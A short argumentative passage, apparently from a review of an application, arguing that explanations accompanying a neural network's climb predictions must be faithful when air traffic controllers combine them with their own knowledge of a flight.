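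This reply does not quite establish that the reasons must be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation helped users find wrong answers without describing the model. If the reasons are meant only to direct controllers' attention, the applicant should test whether controllers find more errors with them than without them. An honest statement of reliability might direct their attention better.

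Faithfulness is necessary when controllers combine the reasons with what they know about the flight. Suppose a controller notices that the flight plan has the wrong registration mark but the right aircraft type. The message lists the type as a main reason and does not mention the registration, so the controller reasonably trusts the prediction without checking it. If the network relied on the registration, it has predicted the climb of a different aircraft.
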